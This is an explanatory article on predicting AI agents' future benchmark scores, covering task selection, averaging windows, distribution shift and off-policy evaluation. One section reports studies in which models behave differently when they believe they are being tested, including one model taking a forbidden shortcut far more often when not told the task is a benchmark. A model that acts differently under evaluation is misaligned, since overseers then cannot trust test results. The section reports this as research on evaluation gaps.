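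Agents' scores were harder to predict than their rankings. Across eight benchmarks, predictions explained an average of 90% of the variation in scores when the evaluator predicted each agent's score using all the other agents. This fell to 71% when only earlier agents were available and to 65% for agents in an unfamiliar harness. The rank correlations stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 in all three tests. These averages use the task-selection method that worked best on each benchmark, so an evaluator who must choose a method in advance should expect lower figures.

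Ndzomga explains the difference with a simple equation. If x is an agent's score on the selected tasks, its score on the whole benchmark is roughly

y = ax + b + ε

An evaluator needs to know a and b to predict y, and both can change when a new harness appears. Ranking the agents only requires that a is positive and that the remaining errors ε are smaller than the gaps between agents.

This can save money, but it isn't a forecast from old scores, because each new agent had to attempt the selected tasks. Those 39 tasks also count toward the full score on all 89, so 44% of that score is already known and part of the agreement is built in. The study shows that rankings can hold when new agents are added, but it didn't test whether they hold when the tasks change, because the benchmark's tasks stayed the same.

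Ndzomga also warns that a large jump in ability could make the selected tasks too easy to distinguish between new agents, and recommends occasionally running the full benchmark and selecting new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75.

### How many months to average

An evaluator who does forecast from old scores has to decide how far back to go. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks a month and its true success rate is near 80%, but the rate falls by one point every month. One month's score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. Averaging k months divides this by √k but makes the average out of date. The middle of the window is (k + 1)/2 months before the month being predicted, so the average will be that many points too high. The typical error, combining both sources, is

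E(k) = √(4²/k + ((k + 1)/2)²)

For one month, this is √(16 + 1), or 4.1 points. For three months it is 3.1 points, and for 12 months it is 6.6. Three months is the best choice here, but the best choice differs for other workloads.

| Months averaged | 100 tasks a month, falling 1 point a month | 100 tasks a month, no change | 1,000 tasks a month, falling 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
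| 3 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

With 1,000 tasks a month, the latest score is precise enough to use alone. If the success rate isn't changing, the longest window is best. These errors are for predicting the agent's true success rate next month. Next month's published score will also vary by chance, because it will come from another 100 tasks. Predicting that score raises the errors in the first column to 5.7, 5.0 and 7.7 points.

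If the fall is steady, the evaluator can do better still by fitting a straight line to all 12 months. This removes the error from the drift and leaves a typical error of about 2.5 points. But that advantage depends on the drift continuing in the same direction at the same speed. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, a straight line predicted yearly scores much worse than persistence did.

### Choosing the window from the data

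In practice, nobody knows how fast the success rate is changing. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) presents a method that uses the results to choose the window. Like ADWIN, the method checks for differences between old and recent results that are too large to be chance. It estimates the current success rate but doesn't forecast the next one.

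The error from averaging the last k months is, with high probability, no larger than the sum of two parts:

error ≤ φ(k) + ψ(k)

φ(k) is the largest difference between the current success rate and the rate in any month of the window. It can only grow as the window gets longer. ψ(k) allows for chance and generally shrinks. The evaluator can estimate ψ(k) from the number and spread of the results but can't observe φ(k), because the true success rates are unknown.

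The method estimates φ(k) by comparing the window with every shorter one. It takes the difference between the two averages and subtracts the allowances for chance in both. Anything left over is a sign that the longer window contains outdated results. In symbols, with S̄ for an average and hats for estimates,

φ̂(k) = the largest value of |S̄ₖ − S̄ᵢ| − ψ̂(k) − ψ̂(i) for i ≤ k, or zero if that is negative

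The evaluator then uses the window with the smallest φ̂(k) + ψ̂(k).

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks a month, and its success rate was 90% until it fell to 60% three months ago. With the settings from Han and colleagues' experiments, the allowance is 2.2 points for a three-month window and 1.8 for a four-month one. The average success rate is 60% over three months and 67.5% over four. This 7.5-point difference exceeds the sum of the two allowances by 3.5 points, so the four-month window's total is 3.5 + 1.8 = 5.3 points. The three-month window's total is just its allowance, 2.2 points. Longer windows have higher totals than the four-month one, so the method uses exactly the three months since the fall.

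A change is harder to detect when it is slow and there is less data. Suppose the agent with 100 tasks a month, whose success rate falls one point a month, has now reached 80%. Its 12-month average is 85.5%, which is 5.5 points above the latest month's rate. But the allowances for the two windows are 2.5 and 9.8 points, so the method treats the difference as possibly due to chance. It finds no problem with any other window either, so it averages all 12 months and overestimates the current success rate by those 5.5 points.

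Han and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant and a factor that grows slowly with the number of periods, the method's error is no larger than the smallest value of φ(k) + ψ(k) across all windows. It therefore does nearly as well as an evaluator who knew how the success rate had changed and chose the window with the smallest error bound. The guarantee requires independent results and a loss with a known range. The result with 100 tasks a month is consistent with it, because no window has a small error bound with so little data.

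The proof also shows that if there is one result per period and the success rate changes by at most Δ between periods, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error with that window is proportional to Δ^(1/3). If the rate can change eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error is twice as large.

The method compares two models by the difference between their results on each task, which removes changes that affect both equally. For more than two, it runs a knockout tournament. Han and colleagues tested the tournament by choosing among models that predict apartment prices, using 16 years of sales in Dubai. The chosen models had an average squared error of 0.071, compared with 0.069 for models chosen using the best fixed window (four months) and 0.095 for those chosen using the longest. In a test on scientific papers, whose topics changed slowly,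 a fixed window of 64 weeks did better than the tournament, but using only the latest week did much worse.

The method doesn't use trends or seasons. If an online shop's agent always gets harder requests in December, last December's results may predict this December's score better than November's do, but the window can't include last December without including every month in between.

### From one dataset to another

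Long before they worked on agents, researchers studied whether old scores predict new ones when tasks differ between hospitals, countries or websites. In the best-known study, *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models, mostly image classifiers, and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar data. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale without limits at 0% and 100%, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of datasets.

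For 1,060 classifiers of small photographs, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a new test set built to resemble the old one. Another test used satellite images from 2002 to 2013 as the familiar data and images from 2016 to 2018 as the new data, and scored each model on the world region where it performed worst. For 162 models, the line explained 98.4% of the variation.

Accuracy can fall even when the scores lie on a straight line. Suppose the new data lower every model's score by half a unit on the converted scale. A model with 95% accuracy falls to 87%, and one with 80% falls to 63%. Their order is unchanged, but the weaker model loses more accuracy. An evaluator could use the line to predict how another model would do on the new data, but only after testing several models on both datasets to find where the line is.

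The researchers also found exceptions. They tested tumour-detection models on tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The hospitals stained and photographed their samples differently, and accuracy at the familiar hospitals didn't indicate which models could handle this. The linear relationship was also much weaker for some artificial distortions, including random noise added to photographs.

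Language models provide later counterexamples. Thomas and colleagues found pairs of models whose order reversed over time, including large and small models from the same family and versions of one model with and without extended reasoning. Qwen overtook Llama at sorting scientific papers, which could not have happened if all models followed one rising line, as they did in the best cases from 2021. As with the forecasting rankings, even a nearly perfect line may not show which of two similarly accurate models is better.

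### When an agent behaves differently in a test

A score from last week's tests can still be a poor forecast if the agent behaves differently in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied this problem at OpenAI in long tasks where an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

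Models often write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested, and sometimes guess the test's purpose. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

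This experiment shows that beliefs about a test's purpose can change a model's score, but it doesn't prove that they cause the whole gap. The evaluation and production cases tested a similar decision but weren't the same tasks, so some of the gap could come from differences in difficulty. An evaluator could check this by giving a model the same case with and without the features that make it look like a test.

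Newer tests alone wouldn't close this kind of gap, because a model can misunderstand the purpose of a new test as easily as that of an old one. Subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't work either, because the gap varies between models and can change their ranking.

Other experiments also found that the supposed purpose of a test matters, but the direction of the effect varies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B and reported that the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about following instructions than when it thought the test was about safety.

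*WARP*, a study of agents that use web browsers, found that telling the agents they were in an evaluation reduced the success of attacks hidden in web pages by 10.9 points on one benchmark. An unrelated sentence of the same length did not have this effect. Telling the agents about the evaluation made them look safer, which is the opposite of the gap at OpenAI.

Two versions of the same model can also react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence saying that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice describes it as tentative. If it holds more widely, a correction estimated for one version could be badly wrong for the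 next.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method that makes tests resemble real use by having a new model answer requests from recent conversations between users and an older model. Researchers measure how often the new model misbehaves and use that rate to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they tested the method on four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

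The method addresses two weaknesses that OpenAI sees in traditional evaluations: developers choose test cases with particular failures in mind, and models can recognise many of the cases as tests. In the replayed conversations, models mentioned being evaluated about as often as they did in production.

The researchers compared replaying with a persistence forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model. Among the kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. If the two methods were equally good, replaying would be more accurate in at least 8 of 11 cases about 11% of the time.

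The choice of cases also favours replaying, because the cases are ones where rates changed a lot, and persistence is bound to do badly on those. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. A company deciding whether to rely on replaying would need to know its average error on all kinds of misbehaviour, including those whose rates hardly changed.

Replaying also requires recent conversations, which outside researchers usually can't access. OpenAI has looked at whether these researchers could use public collections of conversations instead. These may be older and come from different users, so a forecast based on them could again reflect the wrong mix of tasks.

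### Agents and sudden breaks

The forecasting study by Thomas and colleagues is the best evidence for relying on recent scores, but its models had no tools and mostly answered one question at a time. An agent that takes 50 steps can fail because a website has changed or a server is slow, and websites and servers may change more abruptly than the subjects of patents or news stories. The models also stayed the same throughout the study, so a forecasting method that worked for them may lag behind an agent that learns.

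No method based on past scores can predict a break that has no earlier sign. On SWE-rebench, for example, a persistence forecast, which assumes that scores stay the same, would have missed the whole 16-point average rise between January and February 2026. After removing the error shared by all eight models, the forecast would have been wrong by an average of only 2.7 points. It would also have correctly ranked GPT-5.2 first, but the rest of the ranking changed more, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two months.

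Forecasts also differ in how quickly they adjust to a lasting change in scores. If a score jumps by 16 points and stays there, persistence is wrong for one month, but a 12-month average is still almost 15 points too low in the second month and takes a year to catch up. After a known change to the tasks or the grader, an evaluator should therefore start a new series instead of averaging scores from before and after the change.

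A new model can also cause a break. In July 2026 OpenAI described how a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused its use, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving on those tests made the model safer in production. The new tests could help predict whether the same failures would return, but OpenAI could create them only after seeing the failures in real use.

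## Predicting an untried policy from the logs of another

A new version of an agent has no past scores from which to forecast its performance, and trying it on live tasks can be expensive or do damage. But the operator usually has logs of the current version's work, and can use them to try to estimate how the new version would do next month, when the tasks may have changed again.

Off-policy evaluation predicts how well an untried policy would perform, using the logs of another policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. An episode is one task from start to finish, and its return is the total reward the agent receives in it. If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, a policy's average return is its success rate.

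Replaying old requests, as OpenAI did with conversations, is not enough to evaluate a new version of an agent on longer tasks. If the new version clicks a different link, the logs don't contain the page it would have seen.

### Reweighting logged episodes

The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to episodes in which the current agent acted as the new policy would. Suppose the current agent answers a vague request by asking a question first with probability 0.5, and otherwise starts work at once. The new policy would ask first with probability 0.8. Each logged episode in which the agent asked first gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the others each get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

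If the agent succeeded on 80% of the tasks where it asked and 50% of the others, its own success rate was 65%. The estimate for the new policy is 0.5 × 1.6 × 80% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

When an episode has several steps, its weight is the product of the ratios for each step:

ρ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ)

Here π is the new policy, β is the logged one, and aₜ is the action taken in situation sₜ. Multiplying each episode's return by ρ and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. This requires correct probabilities for the logged actions and a logged policy that has some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

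### Extending the trend

Reweighting estimates how the new policy would have done in the past. Suppose the reweighted success rates for the last three weeks are 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62. Their average is 0.66, but extending a straight line through them gives 0.58 for next week.

The line's forecast equals 4/3 of the latest estimate plus 1/3 of the middle one minus 2/3 of the oldest. A higher success rate three weeks ago lowers the forecast because it makes the decline steeper. These weights also amplify chance variation. If each weekly estimate has a margin of error of 5 points, the margin is about 3 points for the average and almost 8 for the forecast.

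Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) proposed this combination of reweighting and forecasting in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, using ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models, instead of a straight line. Their main application was websites that choose which promotion to show each visitor, with orders as the reward. In three years of data from one company, the expected return differed between the first and second 500 days by more than chance could easily explain (p < 0.005).

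They then compared ARIMA with the standard method, which averages all the earlier estimates. One test used a simulated car that has to climb a hill and loses about 31% of its acceleration over 20,000 episodes. The others used data from three companies' websites. The table gives the typical error in predicting the next estimate, in the units of each dataset's return.

| Data | Average of earlier estimates | ARIMA |
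|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 68.152 | 17.201 |
| Company 1 (large changes) | 0.006811 | 0.00334 |
| Company 2 (mild changes) | 0.00029 | 0.000248 |
| Company 3 (little change) | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Forecasting halved the error for the first company, reduced it by 14% for the second and made no difference for the third. Nobody knows a policy's true return on a real website, so the researchers measured errors against later reweighted estimates, which are noisy. This noise inflates both methods' errors by similar amounts. More seriously, the researchers compared ARIMA only with the average of the whole past. A persistence forecast, which beat such averages for language models' yearly scores, might have achieved much of the improvement.

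An operator can also use the forecast to search for a better policy. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) describes Prognosticator, which adjusts a policy to maximise its forecast return over the coming episodes. Prognosticator's fitted curve, like the straight line, can give old episodes negative weight, so the method may select a policy that would have done badly long ago but has been improving.

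Prognosticator was tested in three simulations: insulin dosing for a patient whose body changes, recommendations to a user whose interests follow seasonal cycles, and navigation towards a moving target. It was compared with one method that learned only from the latest episodes and another that gave all past episodes equal weight. As the environments changed faster, both methods fell further behind Prognosticator in the recommendation and navigation tasks. In the insulin task, only a version of Prognosticator that reduces the influence of extreme weights did well.

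Each method's result came from the best of 2,000 combinations of settings, but an operator would have to choose the settings before seeing the future. In the recommendation task, modeling the trend with curves built from waves or polynomials worked well, but straight lines did poorly. Chandak and colleagues assume that returns change smoothly and that the agent's actions don't cause the change.

### When the agent's actions cause the change

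The last assumption fails for an agent that alters its own future tasks, as an incident agent does when its diagnoses lead engineers to remove the causes of routine faults. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can do its daily job by walking, for a reward of 8, or running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the rewards for both walking and running on later days.

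Suppose each day of running cuts all later rewards by 1%. The logged policy runs on 20% of days, and the new policy would run on 80%. After 100 logged days, the operator reweights the logs and extends the trend by another 100 days. The table gives expected daily rewards.

| Policy | End of the logs | Forecast from the trend, 100 days later | Actual reward, 100 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged (runs on 20% of days) | 6.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
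| New (runs on 80% of days) | 7.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |

Reweighting correctly estimates what the new policy would earn at the end of the logs. But the trend reflects the wear from a robot that mostly walked, about 0.2% a day, while the new policy would cause 0.8% a day. The operator would switch to the new policy and end up with a much lower reward.

Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, reweights the logs twice. It first estimates the new policy's return in each episode, as before. It then estimates how that return changes between episodes, giving more weight to changes that followed behaviour typical of the new policy. In the example, a change after a day of running gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a change after a day of walking gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The average wear becomes 0.2 × 4 × 1% = 0.8% a day, which is correct for the new policy.

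OPEN predicts each return from estimates of earlier returns, and random errors in those estimates make the relationship look weaker than it is. It therefore first smooths each estimate by predicting it from still earlier episodes, whose values are uncorrelated with the error in that estimate. It then forecasts one episode ahead and uses each forecast to make the next.

The researchers tested OPEN on the robot and insulin tasks, a car that wears out faster when driven hard, and a fleet of air ambulances. In each test, it used 2,000 logged episodes to predict the average return over the next 200. The error of a plain reweighted average grew as the environments changed faster. Prognosticator's trend did better, and OPEN often did better still, even in the insulin task, where the agent doesn't cause the change. But OPEN's forecasts sometimes varied widely when change was fast.

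These tests were favourable to reweighting. In all of them except the robot's, the logged policy was an even mixture of the new policy and random actions, so the weight for one step could never exceed 2. Two separately developed agents may have much less in common. OPEN also assumes that changes in future returns can be predicted from past returns, which fails if a motor wears out with no visible effect until it breaks. The method gives no confidence intervals, and Chandak and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to use it unmodified where safety is critical.

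### Why long episodes defeat reweighting

Language-model agents often take dozens of steps, and an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose each step offers the same choice as in the first example, with ratios of 1.6 and 0.4. Dividing the number of logged episodes by the average squared weight gives a standard approximation of how many episodes of the new policy itself would be equally informative.

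| Steps per episode | Largest possible weight | Value of 1,000 logged episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 735 episodes |
| 5 | 10 | 215 episodes |
| 10 | 110 | 46 episodes |
| 20 | 12,000 | 2 episodes |

With 20 steps, most weights are close to zero and a few are enormous. The estimate is still right on average, but an operator with one set of logs will usually get a value far too low and occasionally one far too high.

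Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on four agent benchmarks, including a simulated online shop, in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. The importance weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. When the researchers used importance sampling to rank policies of known quality, the rankings had an average correlation of −0.61 with the true ones, even though the researchers supplied the logged action probabilities.

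Their alternative is to learn a world model, a simulator of the environment, from the logs. The new agent chooses an action, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, and the two alternate until the episode ends. The method needs no weights, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true rankings.

The six comparisons are promising but weak evidence. Five of them ranked only five policies, all versions of one agent that differed in how often they took random actions, from 0% to 100% of the time. Telling these apart should be easier than ranking two good agents. Chance could plausibly explain the correlation in three of the six comparisons. The predicted success rates may also be inaccurate even when the ranking is correct. The benchmarks did not change, so the tests don't show whether a simulator trained on last month's logs would predict next month's results.

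### Working without action probabilities

An operator often doesn't know how likely the logged agent was to take each action, because many suppliers don't reveal these probabilities and may later delete the model. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) therefore replaces the probabilities with similarity of meaning. It needs human-graded responses from the old model and ungraded responses from the new one. Like Li's monitoring method, it corrects a language-model judge's scores using the judge's errors on the graded sample, but it gives the most weight to old responses that resemble the new model's.

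The method represents each response as a list of numbers and weights the graded responses to minimise the total distance between them and the new responses. In the basic version, a graded response's weight is the share of new responses that are closer to it than to any other graded response. In simulations with 1,000 graded and 2,000 ungraded cases, this gave smaller errors than either importance sampling or correcting the judge without reweighting.

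Similarity can mislead, though, because two texts that differ only by a negation may have very different consequences, as Liu and colleagues point out. Xiang and colleagues also evaluate single responses and assume that both models receive requests from the same distribution, so their method corrects for a change of model but not for a change in the tasks.

For single responses, the operator may not need to reweight anything. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that generating new responses with a language model is cheap and that grading them is the main expense. It therefore includes an option in which the new model answers the prompts itself and a judge, calibrated against trusted grades, scores the answers. An agent that sends emails or changes a database can't safely repeat old tasks this way without a copy of the environment.

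### Reducing the number of choices

Another approach is to evaluate only a few high-level decisions. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied importance sampling to a health coach built on a language model. They considered only which of three tools it used, if any, and whether its reply was concise or detailed, and ignored the exact wording. This left eight possible actions per turn.

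The data were 280 rated turns from seven students. On a combined measure of satisfaction, tool success and engagement, always using a tool scored 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524) and never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The ranking reversed on an unweighted measure without satisfaction, where never using a tool scored 0.328 and always using one scored 0.229. Always using tools appeared to harm users who had low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities.

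The logs did not contain the action probabilities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with a model whose tool probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. For example, if the coach had used a tool with probability 0.46 but the model estimated 0.30, a policy that always uses that tool would get a weight of 3.3 instead of 2.2. The researchers evaluated each turn separately and don't claim to predict the effect on a whole conversation. They also did not fit a trend over time.

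### Actions and seasons missing from the logs

If the logged agent never took an action, the logs contain no data on its results, just as they contain none on a type of incident that an agent never handled. Weighting cannot supply the missing data, but a low average weight can be a sign of the problem. The weights should average about 1, but would average about 0.8 if the new policy used a new tool on 20% of tasks. A world model can be used to estimate results for the new tool, but the estimate would rest on a guess about how the environment responds.

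The logs have a similar gap in time, because they contain nothing from next month. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) argue that Prognosticator's trend is unreliable because dividing the logs into many periods leaves little data in each, and because a period's number is a poor basis for predicting the next period.

Shimizu and colleagues instead use past periods that resemble the future one. To predict how a new policy would perform in a coming December, their method takes logs from earlier Decembers, reweights them for the new policy's actions, and uses a separate model to adjust for other differences between the years. On synthetic and real recommendation data, it was more accurate than the existing methods they tested. The logs must include at least one earlier December, and the forecast will be wrong if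 the coming one differs in ways the model misses. The method also covers only single decisions, so it doesn't solve the problem of long episodes.

An operator can make future logs more useful for predicting untried policies by having the current agent choose at random among a few acceptable options and recording the probability of each. If the agent asks a question first on 10% of tasks, 1,000 logged tasks will include about 100 relevant examples for a policy that would always ask first, compared with none if the agent never asks first.
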